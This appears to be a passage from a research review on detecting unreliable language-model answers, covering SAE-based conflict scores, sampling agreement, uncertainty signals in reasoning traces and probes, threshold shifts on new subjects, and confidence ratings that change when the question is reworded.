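A conflict score based on SAE features requires the model's weights and an SAE trained for that model. Outside users of a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra have neither, so only its developer could use the method. Token probabilities are sometimes available without the weights. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, had access to them for GPT-4o.

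Computation is a much smaller obstacle. Encoding one activation vector with a Gemma Scope SAE takes 2,304 × 16,384 multiplications, or about 38 million. Processing one token with Gemma-2-2B takes roughly 2.6 billion, so the encoding adds about 1.5% for that token. Computing the rivalry score requires only one encoding per question. Training an SAE for each new model and checking which threshold works take more work.

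When a model's activations and probabilities are unavailable, repeated sampling may be the only good way to flag unreliable answers. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on Apple devices. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99% and predicted its errors barely better than chance. Agreement among five samples beat the best signal from a single answer by 0.194 in AUROC on trivia and by 0.108 on mathematics. Repeated sampling takes several times as much computation, which on a phone also means longer waits and shorter battery life.

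### Long answers and reasoning

A single score is of little use for a long answer, because the answer can contain one wrong date among twenty correct facts. The system would have to score each claim separately, which is impossible with a conflict score computed at the end of the prompt.

Written reasoning gives more chances to detect an error before the answer. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) describes how uncertainty changes over a response, using features such as its slope. Across five models and two sets of reasoning problems, these features predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.807. Using only the first few hundred tokens gave 0.801, so a system could stop a doubtful attempt early. But a predictor can also score this high by recognising hard questions, as Kirin found with hidden-state probes.

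In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) distinguish committed reasoning failures, in which a model settles on a wrong path early, from failures in which uncertainty builds up throughout. Their predictions about these patterns held in 20 of 23 combinations of model and dataset. A conflict score would have to catch a committed failure before the model settles, because there may be little sign of a competing path afterwards.

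A model's stated confidence rarely shows where it goes wrong. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, examined 2,017 errors by four models on mathematics problems they could sometimes solve. At the first mistake, their average stated confidence was between 95.1% and 99.9%, but they could often recover if Theron inserted an expression of doubt at that point. An accurate internal warning would therefore be valuable, because the model can act on it without already having the right answer.

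In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe was less likely to detect failures caused by a lack of ability than near misses. Reasoning length, answer form and problem difficulty also predicted correctness, so they may account for part of the probe's success.

### New kinds of questions

A threshold can stop working even if the AUROC stays the same. Suppose that, in the normal model, a new subject lowers the scores of both right and wrong answers by half a standard deviation. The ranking is unchanged, but the old threshold now flags 22% of the right answers instead of 10%. A system therefore needs some labelled answers from each new subject to check its threshold, which removes part of the advantage of a conflict score that can be computed without labels.

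Small changes in wording can change a model's stated confidence. When Meyer and colleagues paraphrased their request for a confidence rating, the ratings for 9.1% of a DeepSeek model's answers crossed a cutoff of 0.8, although the answers were the same. Rewording the question and counting how many flags change would be a useful check on any deployed conflict score.
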